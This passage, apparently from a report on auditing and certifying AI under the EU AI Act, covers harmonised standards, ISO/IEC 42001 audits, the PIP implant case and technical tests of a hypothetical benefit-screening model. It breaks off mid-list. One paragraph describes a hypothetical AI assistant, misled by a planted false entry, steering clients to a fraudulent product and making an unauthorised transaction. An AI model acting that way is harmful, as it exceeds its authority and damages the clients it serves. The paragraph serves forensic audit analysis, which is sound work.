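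The amendment does not address another of their objections. AI in a product counts as high-risk only if the product needs third-party assessment, and EU law exempts most custom-made medical devices from that assessment, including some in the highest risk class. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, where a wrong decision could kill the patient. None of the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to such software. They think this gap is probably unintended and want it fixed urgently, but the adopted text contains no fallback for it.

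Machinery no longer follows this route because the amendment moved it to Section B of Annex I, which also covers vehicles. Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to products in that section. The Commission must instead add comparable AI requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Notified bodies for the remaining products can assess AI under their existing status if their earlier approval covered their competence for this work, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. An accredited assessment body becomes a notified body only when a member state designates it and notifies the Commission. BSI's temporary accreditation from the Dutch authority, for example, is evidence of competence but not a designation.

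Jacobs and colleagues identified a gap in internal control that still applies to the benefit model. The company checks its quality management system once, and no outsider later checks whether it still works. The amendment closed this gap for AI systems in lifts, but not for those used in benefits, schools and courts.

### Harmonised standards and the missing numbers

The AI Act states its requirements in general terms, and harmonised standards are supposed to turn them into something an engineer can follow. The Commission requests these standards, CEN and CENELEC write them, and the Commission cites the accepted ones in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows a cited standard, authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called a presumption of conformity, and an authority can rebut it with evidence that the system falls short. A provider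 may comply in some other way, but then has to show that its own solution meets the requirements.

The Act's first harmonised standard is EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management for high-risk AI. The Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that the Official Journal had cited it, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), an article on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es. A company that follows the standard can expect authorities to presume that its quality management system meets Article 17. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give a company that presumption.

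EN 18286 concerns the organisation, however, and gives no presumption that a model is accurate or that staff can oversee it. A provider of biometric systems also cannot choose internal control based on this standard, because that choice depends on standards for the requirements that apply to the system itself.

A standard on the assessments themselves, prEN 18285, is also being drafted. VDE, the German electrical engineering association, says it sets out the phases of an assessment, the types of evidence needed for each requirement, and the division of roles between provider and assessor. It should help notified bodies reach consistent results.

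Jacobs and colleagues note that critics question whether the process for developing these standards is transparent and democratic enough, and whether fundamental rights can be translated into technical requirements at all. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) took up the first concern on 27 November.

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A standards committee could try to replace that word with a number, such as the 3% limit on wrong flags in the welfare office's certificate. Under that limit, honest people can still account for 57% of the 10,000 files that reach the office's investigators. The other 4,300 files are false claims, fewer than half of the 10,000 false claims among all the applications.

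If a second office receives just as many applications but only 2,000 are false, the model will flag 860 false claims and 5,940 honest applicants at the same detection rate and 3% limit. About 87% of the people under investigation will be honest. The model has met the limit in both offices, but an investigator in the second would be wrong to treat a flag as strong evidence.

A committee could choose a different measure, such as the share of flagged people who are honest, but it would be deciding how many honest people an office may investigate to catch one false claim. That is a political judgement about public money and the treatment of claimants, and engineers have no special authority to make it for every welfare office in Europe. The committee can more easily standardise which error rates to measure, for which groups, on what data, and how to justify the limit.

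Under internal control, the software company would set its own limit and then judge whether it had met it. A voluntary certification scheme can do better because its owner can set the limit with the office and with people who represent applicants, before anyone has seen the test results.

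## Auditing the organisation: process-based assurance

Suppose the welfare office asks its supplier for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. To get one, the supplier has to satisfy an outside auditor that it looks for the risks in its AI, assigns people to deal with them and corrects what goes wrong. Because this is process-based assurance, the supplier doesn't have to prove that its benefit model is accurate, and the auditor may never see the model score an application.

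### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The company begins with a scope statement, which lists the products, teams and locations that its management system covers. The auditor checks only those. If the scope is "development of the benefit-screening model", the company may have left out the consultants who help each customer choose a threshold. The certificate then doesn't cover the choice of threshold, which determines how many honest people the model flags, so a buyer should read the scope statement first.

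Clauses 4 to 10 of ISO 42001 contain the requirements. *What Are the ISO 42001 Requirements?* (Sajewski, 2024), written for the audit firm Schellman, explains them one by one. The last column of the table shows how they apply to the benefit model.

| Clause | What the company must do | What it might show the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Set the scope and identify the issues and outside parties that matter | A list of affected parties that includes applicants as well as the office |
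| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign roles and authority | The name of a manager who can stop a release |
| 6. Planning | Set objectives, assess and treat risks, and assess the effects on individuals, groups and society | An assessment of what a delayed payment does to a family |
| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and controlled documents | Training records for the engineers who check for bias |
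| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans, control changes and suppliers, and repeat the assessments at planned intervals or after significant changes | A new risk assessment for version 2.2 |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Measure results, run internal audits and hold management reviews | Monthly error reports, and minutes of the meeting that discussed them |
| 10. Improvement | Find the causes of nonconformities, meaning failures to meet a requirement, and correct them | A record of why a batch of wrong flags occurred and what the company changed |

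A company that already holds a certificate for quality or information security will recognise most of this. Sajewski singles out the impact assessment in clause 6 as going further than other familiar ISO standards. It has to cover possible misuse of the AI as well as its intended use.

Annex A adds 38 controls under nine objectives. *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (AI Management System)*, an online index of the standard, gives their subjects as policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, life cycle, data, information for interested parties, use, and third parties. A company need not adopt every control, but as Mohandas explains in an introduction to the annex, it must write a statement of applicability justifying the controls it includes and those it leaves out. Annex B gives guidance on implementing the controls, and a company may adopt, modify or ignore that guidance, according to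 Splunk's *What Is ISO 42001 for AI?* Two certified companies can therefore work quite differently, and a buyer has to ask for the statement of applicability to find out how.

The clauses and annexes of ISO/IEC 42001 don't limit how often a model may be wrong. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) points out that it is a standard for management systems, not a technical specification for individual AI systems. The audit would cover the 3% limit on wrong flags only if the company had adopted it as an objective or promised it to the office.

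### From document review to certificate

Certification bodies follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for those that audit AI management systems. The initial audit has two stages. In the first, the auditor reads the scope statement, the AI policy, the risk and impact assessments and the statement of applicability, and checks whether the company has planned or carried out an internal audit and management review. If the company looks ready, the auditor then checks, usually on site, whether people do what the documents describe.

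Auditors can't read every record, so they take samples. Suppose a company changed its model or settings 40 times last year and skipped the required bias check for four of those changes. An auditor who picks eight changes at random has a 39% chance of missing all four. If the company suggests which files to look at, the chance of missing them is probably higher. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the audit report to include a disclaimer about sampling, but the report usually goes to the company rather than its customers.

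An auditor who finds a skipped check records a nonconformity. It is minor if it looks like an isolated lapse and major if it casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its intended results, for instance because nobody has checked any release for bias for several months. The company then has to find the cause and propose a correction. The certification body must verify that the company has corrected any major nonconformity before it issues a certificate, but for a minor one it only has to accept the company's plan. A newly certified company may therefore still have known faults in its procedures. Someone who took no part in the audit makes the final decision on certification.

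### Monitoring the benefit model

One of the life-cycle controls in Annex A concerns the operation and monitoring of an AI system after delivery. For the benefit model, an auditor would probably accept evidence such as:

- a monitoring plan that names the measures, the responsible engineer and an alert limit of 3.5% for wrong flags
- three monthly reports, chosen by the auditor, that each put the rate of wrong flags at about 3%
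- the file on an alert in July, when the rate reached 3.8%, with the cause and the correction
- minutes of a management review that discussed these reports.

All of this could be in order while the model makes far more errors in one district than elsewhere. Suppose 19,000 of the 190,000 honest applicants live there and the model wrongly flags 12% of them, or 2,280 people. It wrongly flags only 2% of the other 171,000, or 3,420 people. The total is 5,700 wrong flags, which is exactly 3% of honest applicants, so the monthly reports look fine. A good auditor might ask why the company doesn't break the figure down by district. But if the company's impact assessment never identified location as a risk, the auditor has little basis for requiring it to do so.

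The reports also contain no direct information about the false claims that the model misses, because investigators open only the flagged files. If the model starts to miss more of them, investigators will find fewer false claims, and the company could easily mistake this for a fall in fraud. Investigating a small random sample of unflagged applications would show which had happened, but ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require one. The company also couldn't arrange this alone, because it depends on the welfare office to investigate files and report the results, and the office is outside the scope of the company's certificate.

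### What process evidence adds

The office can learn little about version 2.2 from a test of version 2.1. An audit of the company's release procedure is relevant to both, and to later versions, as long as the company keeps following the procedure. An audit can also cover how the company handles complaints, which no test of the model can. If a lawyer complains that the model keeps flagging people from one housing estate, the office needs a supplier that logs the complaint, looks for other people affected and warns its other customers. An auditor can check how the company handled the last such complaint.

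Process evidence may also help with risks that nobody has thought to test for. A laboratory can only measure harms that someone has already identified, but a company that reviews complaints, talks to investigators and repeats its impact assessment may find new ones.

The argument is weak because staff can follow a procedure faithfully and still run a harmful system, as in the district example. Autischer and colleagues saw a mild version of this when they assessed their own facial emotion recognition system, which came from an interactive art installation. They worked through the questions on reliability and fairness in a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The original data was too limited to check fairness across demographic groups. Technical testing then exposed further problems, including inconsistent performance, and they concluded that an assessment based on documents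 alone could miss such problems. This is a single case, and the developers were also the assessors, but they had no reason to make their own model look worse.

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 only in December 2023, so the better evidence on what a management-system certificate predicts comes from older standards. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Levine and Toffel estimated how likely each company was to adopt the standard, given its characteristics, then compared adopters with similar non-adopters. Adoption was rare, averaging about 0.6% of companies a year in their data, according to the online appendix.

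The adopters were far less likely to go out of business afterwards. Among the survivors, the adopters' sales, employment, payroll and average earnings grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

These results are more encouraging for the companies than for the people a certificate is supposed to protect. Of the outcomes studied, injuries most resemble harm from a bad model, and the benefit there was small. Matching only accounts for differences the researchers measured, so it can't rule out that better managers both adopt the standard and run healthier companies. A company can also prosper without improving its product.

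An average can also hide companies that changed nothing. Researchers who study ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, use the term "decoupling" when a company writes the procedures and passes the audit but carries on much as before. An auditor can find decoupling by comparing the documents with what staff do on an ordinary day, but this is difficult when the company knows the date of the audit.

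### The PIP breast implants

The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) passed its audits for years while it filled breast implants with an unapproved silicone gel. Up to 400,000 women in as many as 65 countries may have received its implants, according to Crown Office Chambers' *Success for women affected by PIP implants in recent French Court ruling*.

PIP had chosen the German firm TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, sets out what the firm assessed. TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system for design, manufacture and final inspection in October 1997, and renewed the approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007. After breast implants moved into the highest risk class in EU law, it also examined the design file and certified the design in March 2004. The file specified a gel from the American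 supplier NuSil, but by the time the certificate was issued, PIP had been using the unapproved gel for more than a year.

French health inspectors discovered the substitution in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation the same month. Because the implants could rupture early and the gel caused inflammation, health authorities advised women to have them removed as a precaution. A court later convicted PIP's managers of fraud.

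TÜV Rheinland had not tested the implants. In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), it maintains that its job under the regulations was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test finished products. The criminal courts found that TÜV Rheinland was itself a victim of the fraud. In the civil case, a commercial court in Toulon noted that TÜV Rheinland had never taken an implant from the production line for analysis or visited NuSil, and that it gave PIP's managers advance notice of its audits. PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they learned of an audit.

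But PIP's own records still contained some of the evidence. The company deleted its purchases of unapproved gel from the purchasing database but did not falsify the entries for NuSil, the approved gel. Purchases of NuSil gel dropped sharply from 2002. In 2004 PIP bought none, yet it made about 20,000 of the implants that year, as many as in the previous three years together. Audits between November 2004 and February 2009 covered the purchasing department, but the auditors did not act on the mismatch.

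TÜV Rheinland argued in court that auditors work by sampling. They review documents, question employees and follow a few randomly chosen batches through production. The firm said that matching gel purchases with implants would have meant picking out one gel among many raw materials and allowing for stocks and cancelled orders, and that it had seen no sign that justified the effort. It also argued that the rupture rate for PIP's gel implants between 2002 and 2007 was around 0.04%, in line with other manufacturers. These are fair objections to checking every material at every audit, but they poorly explain why auditors overlooked a year without any purchases of the only approved gel.

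#### What the courts held

Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. The German courts that first heard her claim dismissed it because, as the law firm Noerr reports, they held that TÜV Rheinland had to inspect only PIP's quality system, not the materials it used. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2017) then ruled in *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. However, it had to take all necessary steps once there was evidence that a device might not comply. National law determined whether patients could claim compensation if a notified body failed to do so.

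National courts then reached different results. In *Urteil VII ZR 151/18* (2020), Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that patients could not base a claim on the contract between PIP and the notified body. In France, the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found no fault by TÜV Rheinland in 2015, but the Cour de cassation overturned that decision. In *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), the same appeal court held TÜV Rheinland liable in other proceedings. It accepted claims from 13,456 women and awarded each a provisional €3,000 for anxiety. It rejected claims from 6,205 others because their papers didn't show that they had received the certified model.

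Three months later, a Paris appeal court also found TÜV Rheinland negligent, in a case brought by 2,700 women, according to Reuters' *French court orders damages for victims of PIP breast implant scandal* (2021). The court dismissed the claims of women who had received their implants before September 2006, as TÜV Rheinland noted in its announcement.

The Cour de cassation reviewed both decisions in May 2023. In the Aix case, it upheld the finding that the notified body had failed in its duty of vigilance. The missing purchases were an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit, which would have uncovered the fraud. But it overturned the compensation because the Aix court had blamed the auditors for implants marketed since April 2001, before the fraud began. In the companion ruling, *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), it criticised the Paris court for dating the duty to visit too late,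 from September 2006, although the purchases for 2004 already justified a visit.

The companion ruling also covers the conduct of the auditors from TÜV Rheinland's French sister company, who worked as subcontractors. They had noticed large and recurring problems with sterilisation and complaint handling, but they played these down in their reports, recommended that PIP keep its certification and grew steadily closer to the company.

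The Cour de cassation sent the question of compensation to an appeal court in Lyon. In a separate case in February 2023, the Aix court had awarded 13 women between €7,000 and more than €37,000 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two other rulings, both from 2024, in which the Cour de cassation held that the certifier could be liable.

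#### Checks an AI auditor could borrow

In the PIP case, the most useful check would have been to compare two numbers from different records. An auditor of the software company can make a similar comparison without any expertise in machine learning. The welfare office's logs show which version of the model scored applications each day, and the company's files show which versions it tested. If the office has been running version 2.3 since May and the latest test report covers version 2.1, something has gone wrong with the release procedure, however well it is written. Getting the logs from the office also makes it harder for the company to alter the evidence before the audit.

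A scheme owner can list the signs that oblige an auditor to investigate, such as a mismatch between versions, a missing monitoring report or a run of complaints from one district. Any of these would trigger a test of the model or an unannounced visit. PIP's victims and its certifier spent years in court arguing over which signs should have led the certifier to investigate.

### Conformity and assurance in CEDAR-42001

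A more common worry than fraud is that a company meets a requirement only at a very basic level. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) proposes a way to record how well a company meets each requirement when AI controls physical machines such as robots and cars. It splits clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001 into 159 questions. The assessor first decides from the evidence whether the company conforms on each one. Without changing that decision, a second stage scores the underlying practice from 0 to 4 on five qualities: whether records link it to the requirement, whether staff apply it consistently, whether anyone monitors it, whether it improves after failures, and how well it connects the parts of the system it affects. The assessor also notes which part of the system each finding concerns, such as the sensors, the decision-making or the human supervision. Software then works out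 how strong the practice ought to be, given the harm a failure could cause.

Surve and colleagues tried the method on Meridian Robotics, an invented company that runs a fleet of mobile robots. Meridian conformed on 143 of the 159 questions, or 90%. Only 49 of those 143 practices, or 34%, reached "high assurance", which requires an average score of at least 2.5 for monitoring, improvement and connection between parts. Under four other definitions of high assurance, the share ranged from 22% to 46%. The researchers invented the evidence, scored it and chose the thresholds themselves, so these percentages are not estimates for real companies.

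Meridian's specific faults are more instructive, because an auditor could easily find them in a real company. Meridian has well-tested emergency stops but doesn't monitor how its AI models perform in service. Its scope statement leaves out the communication network that carries stop commands to the robots. Its statement of applicability lists some controls as implemented, with no evidence that anyone uses them. Seven of the findings are major nonconformities, so a certification body would have to withhold the certificate until Meridian corrected them, despite the 90%.

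The second-stage scores come from the same audit records as the decision on conformity, so even a high score is not a test result. Surve and colleagues say their method doesn't replace security or safety testing. They intend it to help a company decide where such testing is most needed.

They also applied it to a real accident. In San Francisco in October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi stopped but then pulled over, as programmed, while the pedestrian was still underneath. Its software had lost track of the person's position, and the remote staff couldn't intervene in time. Investigators later found that Cruise had also communicated and reported the accident poorly.

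The public record was enough to answer only 51 of the 159 questions. Fifty of those answers were nonconformities, in four areas: governance, perception, decision-making and human supervision. One major nonconformity concerned Cruise's disclosures about the crash, and another concerned the software that moved the car after it. An ordinary list of audit findings would rate both equally severe. Also recording where each fault lies shows that the first needs better rules for communication and the second needs engineers to test the control software.

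The count of 50 nonconformities out of 51 may overstate Cruise's failings, because official reports on an accident dwell on failures and seldom describe routine work that went well. Surve and colleagues used the same reports to score Cruise and to interpret the scores, and they don't present the exercise as a validation. The exercise also can't show whether an audit would have prevented the crash, which happened two months before ISO/IEC 42001 came out. An auditor who visited Cruise that summer could have asked how the company checked what its cars do after a collision, but finding out that a car would drive on with a person underneath required testing that situation.

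## Testing the system: technical audits

In a technical audit, an assessor puts the system in chosen situations and measures the result, working from a written list of requirements.

### Auditing the benefit model step by step

Suppose an accredited laboratory audits version 2.1 of the benefit model. It would check many requirements, but one on fairness and one on reliability are enough to show how the procedure works. The results in this example are invented.

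1. Describe the system and its use. The laboratory records the version, the threshold of 0.8, the office whose applications the model will score and what happens after a flag. It also draws a boundary around the object of the test. Here the boundary takes in only the model, leaving out the office's form software and the investigators.

2. List the harms. The laboratory needs to hear from investigators and from people who represent applicants, because the company's engineers may not know what a wrong flag does to a family. Two of the harms on the list are that the model might flag honest people in one district far more often than elsewhere, and that it might flag somebody because of the way a clerk filled in the form.

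3. Turn each harm into a measurable requirement. For fairness, the share of honest applicants who receive a flag must stay below a limit in every district. Comparing the share of all applicants would be easier, since nobody would need to know who was honest, but that share also rises wherever there are more false claims. For reliability, the model must reach the same decision when the same facts arrive in a different form, with few exceptions.

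4. Choose the data and the metric. The fairness metric is the rate of wrong flags in each district, so the laboratory needs past applications with a known outcome. It can't simply take the investigators' old files, because many of those people came under investigation for looking suspicious. The office instead draws 5,000 of last year's applications at random, makes sure that the company never trained the model on them, and has investigators check every one. That is as much work as half a year of flagged files. For reliability, the metric is the share of applications that gain or lose a flag. The laboratory makes a second version of each application, with weekly instead of monthly income, for example, or with an optional field left blank.

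5. Set the limits before testing. The office and the applicants' representatives keep the overall limit of 3% on wrong flags and add a limit of 5% for any single district. For changed decisions they agree on 0.5%, which would mean 1,000 applications a year. They sign and date these figures. If they waited for the results, the company could argue that whatever its model had scored was normal for the industry.

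6. Run the tests. Of the 5,000 applicants, 4,750 turn out to be honest, and the model flags 142 of them. That is 2.99%, just within the overall limit. But 57 of the 142 live in a district with only 475 of the honest applicants, so the rate there is 12%. In the reliability test, the decision changes for 14 of the 5,000 applications, or 0.28%. The model passes on reliability and fails on fairness.

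7. Examine the failures. Laboratory staff read the 57 files and find that 41 of these applicants had moved home within the past year. The district has many short-term lets, and the model tends to give higher scores to people who have just moved. Honest people who move often may be getting too many flags in other districts too, so the laboratory adds a test for them. The 14 changed decisions have a duller explanation: all the scores were close to 0.8, and a tiny difference tipped them over.

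8. Report. The laboratory publishes the version, the data, the limits, both results and a list of what its staff could examine. It doesn't average the results, because good reliability can't make up for unfair treatment of one district. The company may retrain the model and come back, but the laboratory will then need fresh applications, since a company that has seen the failures could fix only those cases.

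### What each level of access allows

The laboratory can only test what the company and the office let it see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, auditors can send inputs to a system and see the outputs. Grey-box access adds some information from inside the system, and white-box access lets them examine the whole model, including its numerical weights. Outside-the-box access covers documents, code, training data and the company's own test results. The table applies similar categories to the benefit model.

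| Access | What the laboratory gets | What it could find | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | A score for any application it submits | Too many wrong flags in one district | The cause, and any fault that its test applications don't trigger |
| Logs and intermediate steps | Records of the data sent to the model, the scores, the versions and the investigators' decisions | An untested version in daily use, or form software that alters the data | Whether a fault began in training |
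| Data and documentation | Training files, the list of fields and the company's test results | Old investigations concentrated in one district, or a bad result that the company left out of its summary | Whether the documents match the model now running |
| Model internals | The model itself, with its weights | Which fields raise the score, and unexpected combinations that trigger a flag | How investigators use the score |

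*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system. Black-box testing works whatever is inside the system, and testers can easily repeat their queries.

Casper and colleagues object that an AI system has far too many possible inputs for auditors to try them all, so the result depends on which ones they think of. A company that knows the tests can also correct the model's answers on those cases without fixing the underlying fault. In the example, it could lower the scores for the one district, and people who had just moved would still get too many flags everywhere else. Auditors with access to the internals can calculate which changes to an input would most affect the output, instead of guessing. They can also retrain the model a little to see whether harmful abilities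 emerge, though this matters more for a general chatbot than for a model that scores forms.

Since 2024, these categories have been used less consistently. Brundage and colleagues use "black-box" for an interface that also reveals the model's written reasoning and the raw scores behind its choice of each word, and that lets auditors turn some safety filters off. Casper and colleagues would have classed access to word probabilities as grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses "grey-box" for the records of a deployed system: its logs, its instructions, the documents it retrieved and the tools it used. Because "grey-box audit" could mean several things, a certificate should list what the auditors received.

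Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the difference with a hypothetical incident. A financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm can compare the logs, instructions and retrieved documents, and may discover that somebody planted a false entry. It can't check whether the fault lies in the model's training, but the model's supplier can. A regulator with only the inputs and outputs has to probe the system from outside or build a substitute model, and will be much less sure of its conclusion. If the supplier has since updated the model without announcing it, the regulator's queries will test a different version from the one that caused the harm.

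External researchers can often only query a system, while the company's own teams may have full access to it, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026). Companies have become more secretive as competition has grown, though some publish at least parts of their models, including Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek.

Recent proposals tie auditors' access to the strength of their conclusions. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out three levels, each combining access to the model with a matching amount of information. The levels are meant to correspond to three standards in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

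Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for companies that build the most capable AI:

- At level 1, auditors typically spend a few weeks querying one system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. They might conclude that they found no evidence of a dangerous ability in that time.
- At level 2, they spend months with logs, internal documents and staff, and repeat some of the company's own tests. They can catch a company that reported only its best results, but probably not a sophisticated fraud.
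- At level 3, they have full access for several years and can examine anything that concerns them.
- At level 4, they also look for deliberate deception, with measures such as unannounced inspections and tests for tampered hardware.

Their very rough estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels, which they considered not yet feasible in January 2026. An audit of a single benefit model should cost much less, but there too, a laboratory that only sent queries can't vouch for how the company trained the model.

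#### Data for a fairness test

When auditors test a fairness requirement, good data can matter more than access to the model's internals. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, trained two models and simulated audits of them. One model predicted whether people on parole in the US state of Georgia would reoffend, and the other predicted which low-income New Yorkers had public health insurance. The researchers measured racial disparities first with complete data, then with data restricted or degraded in ways that real auditors often face.

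Simple counts of right and wrong predictions for each group worked well. They usually stayed accurate after the researchers added random noise to protect privacy, unless the noise was strong or the sample small. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only such counts in 2021, when it investigated the tax administration's fraud detection algorithm for childcare benefits. It couldn't query the model or see the data behind the predictions, but its analysis still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government. The welfare office could publish the same kind of counts for each district every year, which would reveal the 12% but not its cause.

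Individual records allow a deeper analysis but can mislead. When Zaccour and colleagues queried a strongly biased model without one of its important fields, the disparity appeared smaller than it was. Synthetic data, which software generates to resemble real records, was more misleading. Some auditors already use it to protect privacy. The researchers tried four generators, and the synthetic records understated every real disparity. One generator made treatment look equal regardless of the actual disparity.

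Before the office can use applicants' ethnic origin to test for bias, it must show that synthetic records would not be enough. The simulations also give it a good argument for this.

### Testing the model, the application and the deployment

The benefit model passed its reliability test when the laboratory sent data straight to it. Suppose the laboratory repeats the test on the whole product, with clerks typing the same 5,000 cases into the office's form software. This time 90 cases, or 1.8%, gain or lose a flag, so the product exceeds the 0.5% limit and fails, although the model has not changed. When a clerk leaves "months at current address" blank, the software stores a zero, and the model scores the applicant as someone who has just moved.

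A test of the deployment has to include the investigators, because testing only the model or the software wouldn't show how they handle flagged cases. The laboratory could take 100 closed cases in which the model had flagged an honest person, and give each to two investigators who don't know the outcome. One sees the flag and the score, and the other sees only the file. If those who see the flag wrongly refuse 11 claims and the others refuse 3, the flag is influencing decisions. The laboratory can also check whether investigators take longer to clear people from some districts than from others, which would add to the harm done by an unfair flag.

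In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) call checks on how parts work together "system integration audits". Aviation has used them since the 1960s. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX 8 as a warning. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had changed the control software without adequate review, and the pilots had not been trained to counter its errors.

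To find out how far AI auditing has adopted this approach, Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and found 58 that treated integration as a central part of an AI audit. They sorted the audits by where the parts meet:

- Between components of one system, as when form software passes data to a model.
- Between a system and its surroundings, as when investigators act on a score.
- Between several AI systems, as when a language model summarises applicants' letters and the benefit model scores the summaries.

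Even in this selected group, auditors mostly looked at familiar qualities such as technical performance, which 40 of the 58 documents covered. Only six dealt with compatibility between parts, five with completeness (whether a process has everything it needs), and four with oversight (who has the authority to make or overrule a decision). One team claimed to audit systems that classify skin cancer but reported only measurements of the model, such as its sensitivity. An audit of a child-protection tool is a more useful example for the welfare office because it examined how social workers changed or kept their own risk scores after seeing the algorithm's.

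The methods are also immature. Thirty-eight of the documents proposed an audit approach instead of applying an existing one. Nearly three-quarters of the audits were internal, and fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard or certification. Davis and colleagues ran their searches in November 2024, mainly in academic databases, so they may have missed newer methods and much of what audit firms do. Still, a scheme owner who wants to certify the office's use of the model will probably have to design much of the deployment test from scratch.

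### Two trials of the Fraunhofer catalogue

The Fraunhofer AI Assessment Catalogue, published in 2023, is a long questionnaire for assessing an AI application. Assessors first describe the system and its life cycle, then rate how much harm it could cause in six areas: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each area that needs closer study, they set objectives and criteria, record the measures taken and judge the result. Finally, they look for conflicts between areas, such as a privacy measure that makes bias harder to detect.

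Both trials concerned the emotion recogniser mentioned earlier, which comes from RIOT, an art installation that changes its film according to the viewer's facial expression. In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) assessed the publicly available system. Its developers had moved on to other work, so the assessors treated articles, videos and online code as its documentation. They had to assume which version of the model the installation used and which four emotions it recognised.

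The assessors rated four of the six areas as medium risk and examined two of them. On reliability, they judged that the system performed well enough for its purpose but needed better documentation and testing before anyone could certify it. The system failed on fairness. *AI Certification and Assessment Catalogues* (2025), a shorter account of the trial, explains that they didn't calculate any fairness metric because the documentation never defined fairness or the groups to compare.

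For the second trial, reported in January 2026, Autischer and colleagues rebuilt the model so that they could test and improve it. The rebuilt version identified the correct one of four emotions 54% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing. Its average confidence in its answers was only 27%, barely above an even split. Nothing in the documents used in the first trial had indicated these results.

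They then enlarged the model, added a third set of photographs and changed the training method. They also used software to label the people in the photographs by race, gender and age, so any mistakes in those labels affect the fairness results.

| Measure | Result for the improved model |
|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 68.19%, against a minimum of 60% |
| Average confidence | 78.7% |
| Accuracy by gender | Female 69.78%, male 66.22% |
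| Accuracy by race | Caucasian nearly 70%, Asian 67%, African-American 62% |
| Accuracy by age | Above 68% up to age 69, but 45.61% from age 70 |
| Accuracy on blurred images | 54.89% |

Autischer and colleagues concluded that the improved system met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness. The catalogue gave them questions to answer, but they had to decide for themselves what was acceptable. They settled on a minimum accuracy of 60% and accepted a gap of 7.85 percentage points between racial groups. Accuracy for people over 70 was well below the minimum. The assessors accepted this because they couldn't find more training photographs and older people were not the installation's main audience, but they said that other uses would require a fix before certification.

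The rise in the model's confidence from 27% to 78.7% was counted as an improvement, and the original figure was certainly too low. But a model's confidence should match how often it is right. If the confidence and accuracy figures come from the same photographs, the improved model's confidence is about ten percentage points too high. This hardly matters for an art installation, but an investigator who saw "79% likely to be fraud" on a file might rely on the number.

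Neither trial amounted to a conformity assessment under the AI Act. The catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and the assessors covered only two of its six areas. The Act also requires a quality management system, technical documentation, monitoring after sale and a formal declaration of conformity. Self-assessment would not be enough, because a notified body must assess an emotion recogniser until harmonised standards or their substitutes cover all the requirements.

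In the trials, the catalogue's questions led the developers to collect demographic data they would otherwise have lacked. But some questions were nearly duplicates, the process took a long time, and the catalogue gave little guidance on how to answer. In the 2025 trial, Autischer and colleagues also found that the catalogue dealt only with documentation and never directly with code. This helps a company that wants to keep its code secret, but it means assessors could complete the questionnaire without running the system.

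### How CertAInty links objectives to tests

CertAInty, a Swiss certification scheme, connects its requirements more directly to technical tests. Researchers at Zurich University of Applied Sciences are developing it with the certification company CertX. In *AI Assessment in Practice*, Frischknecht-Gruber, Denzel and colleagues explain that they derived the scheme from 38 standards, guidelines and other documents, including the AI Act.

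The scheme consists of objectives, each with one or more "means of compliance". A means of compliance can be a process the company must follow, a document it must keep or a technical method it must apply. One objective, for instance, is to define metrics for the system's performance and reliability. To meet it, a company must choose suitable metrics for each main task, state the performance it expects on training, validation and test data, and justify its choice of metrics.

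For the benefit model, the software company could choose the share of applications that gain or lose a flag when the same facts arrive in a different form. It would state an expected result of 0.5% or less and explain why this metric matters to applicants. The assessor would then look for suitable test methods. CertAInty divides the inputs for reliability tests into three kinds, which for this model might be:

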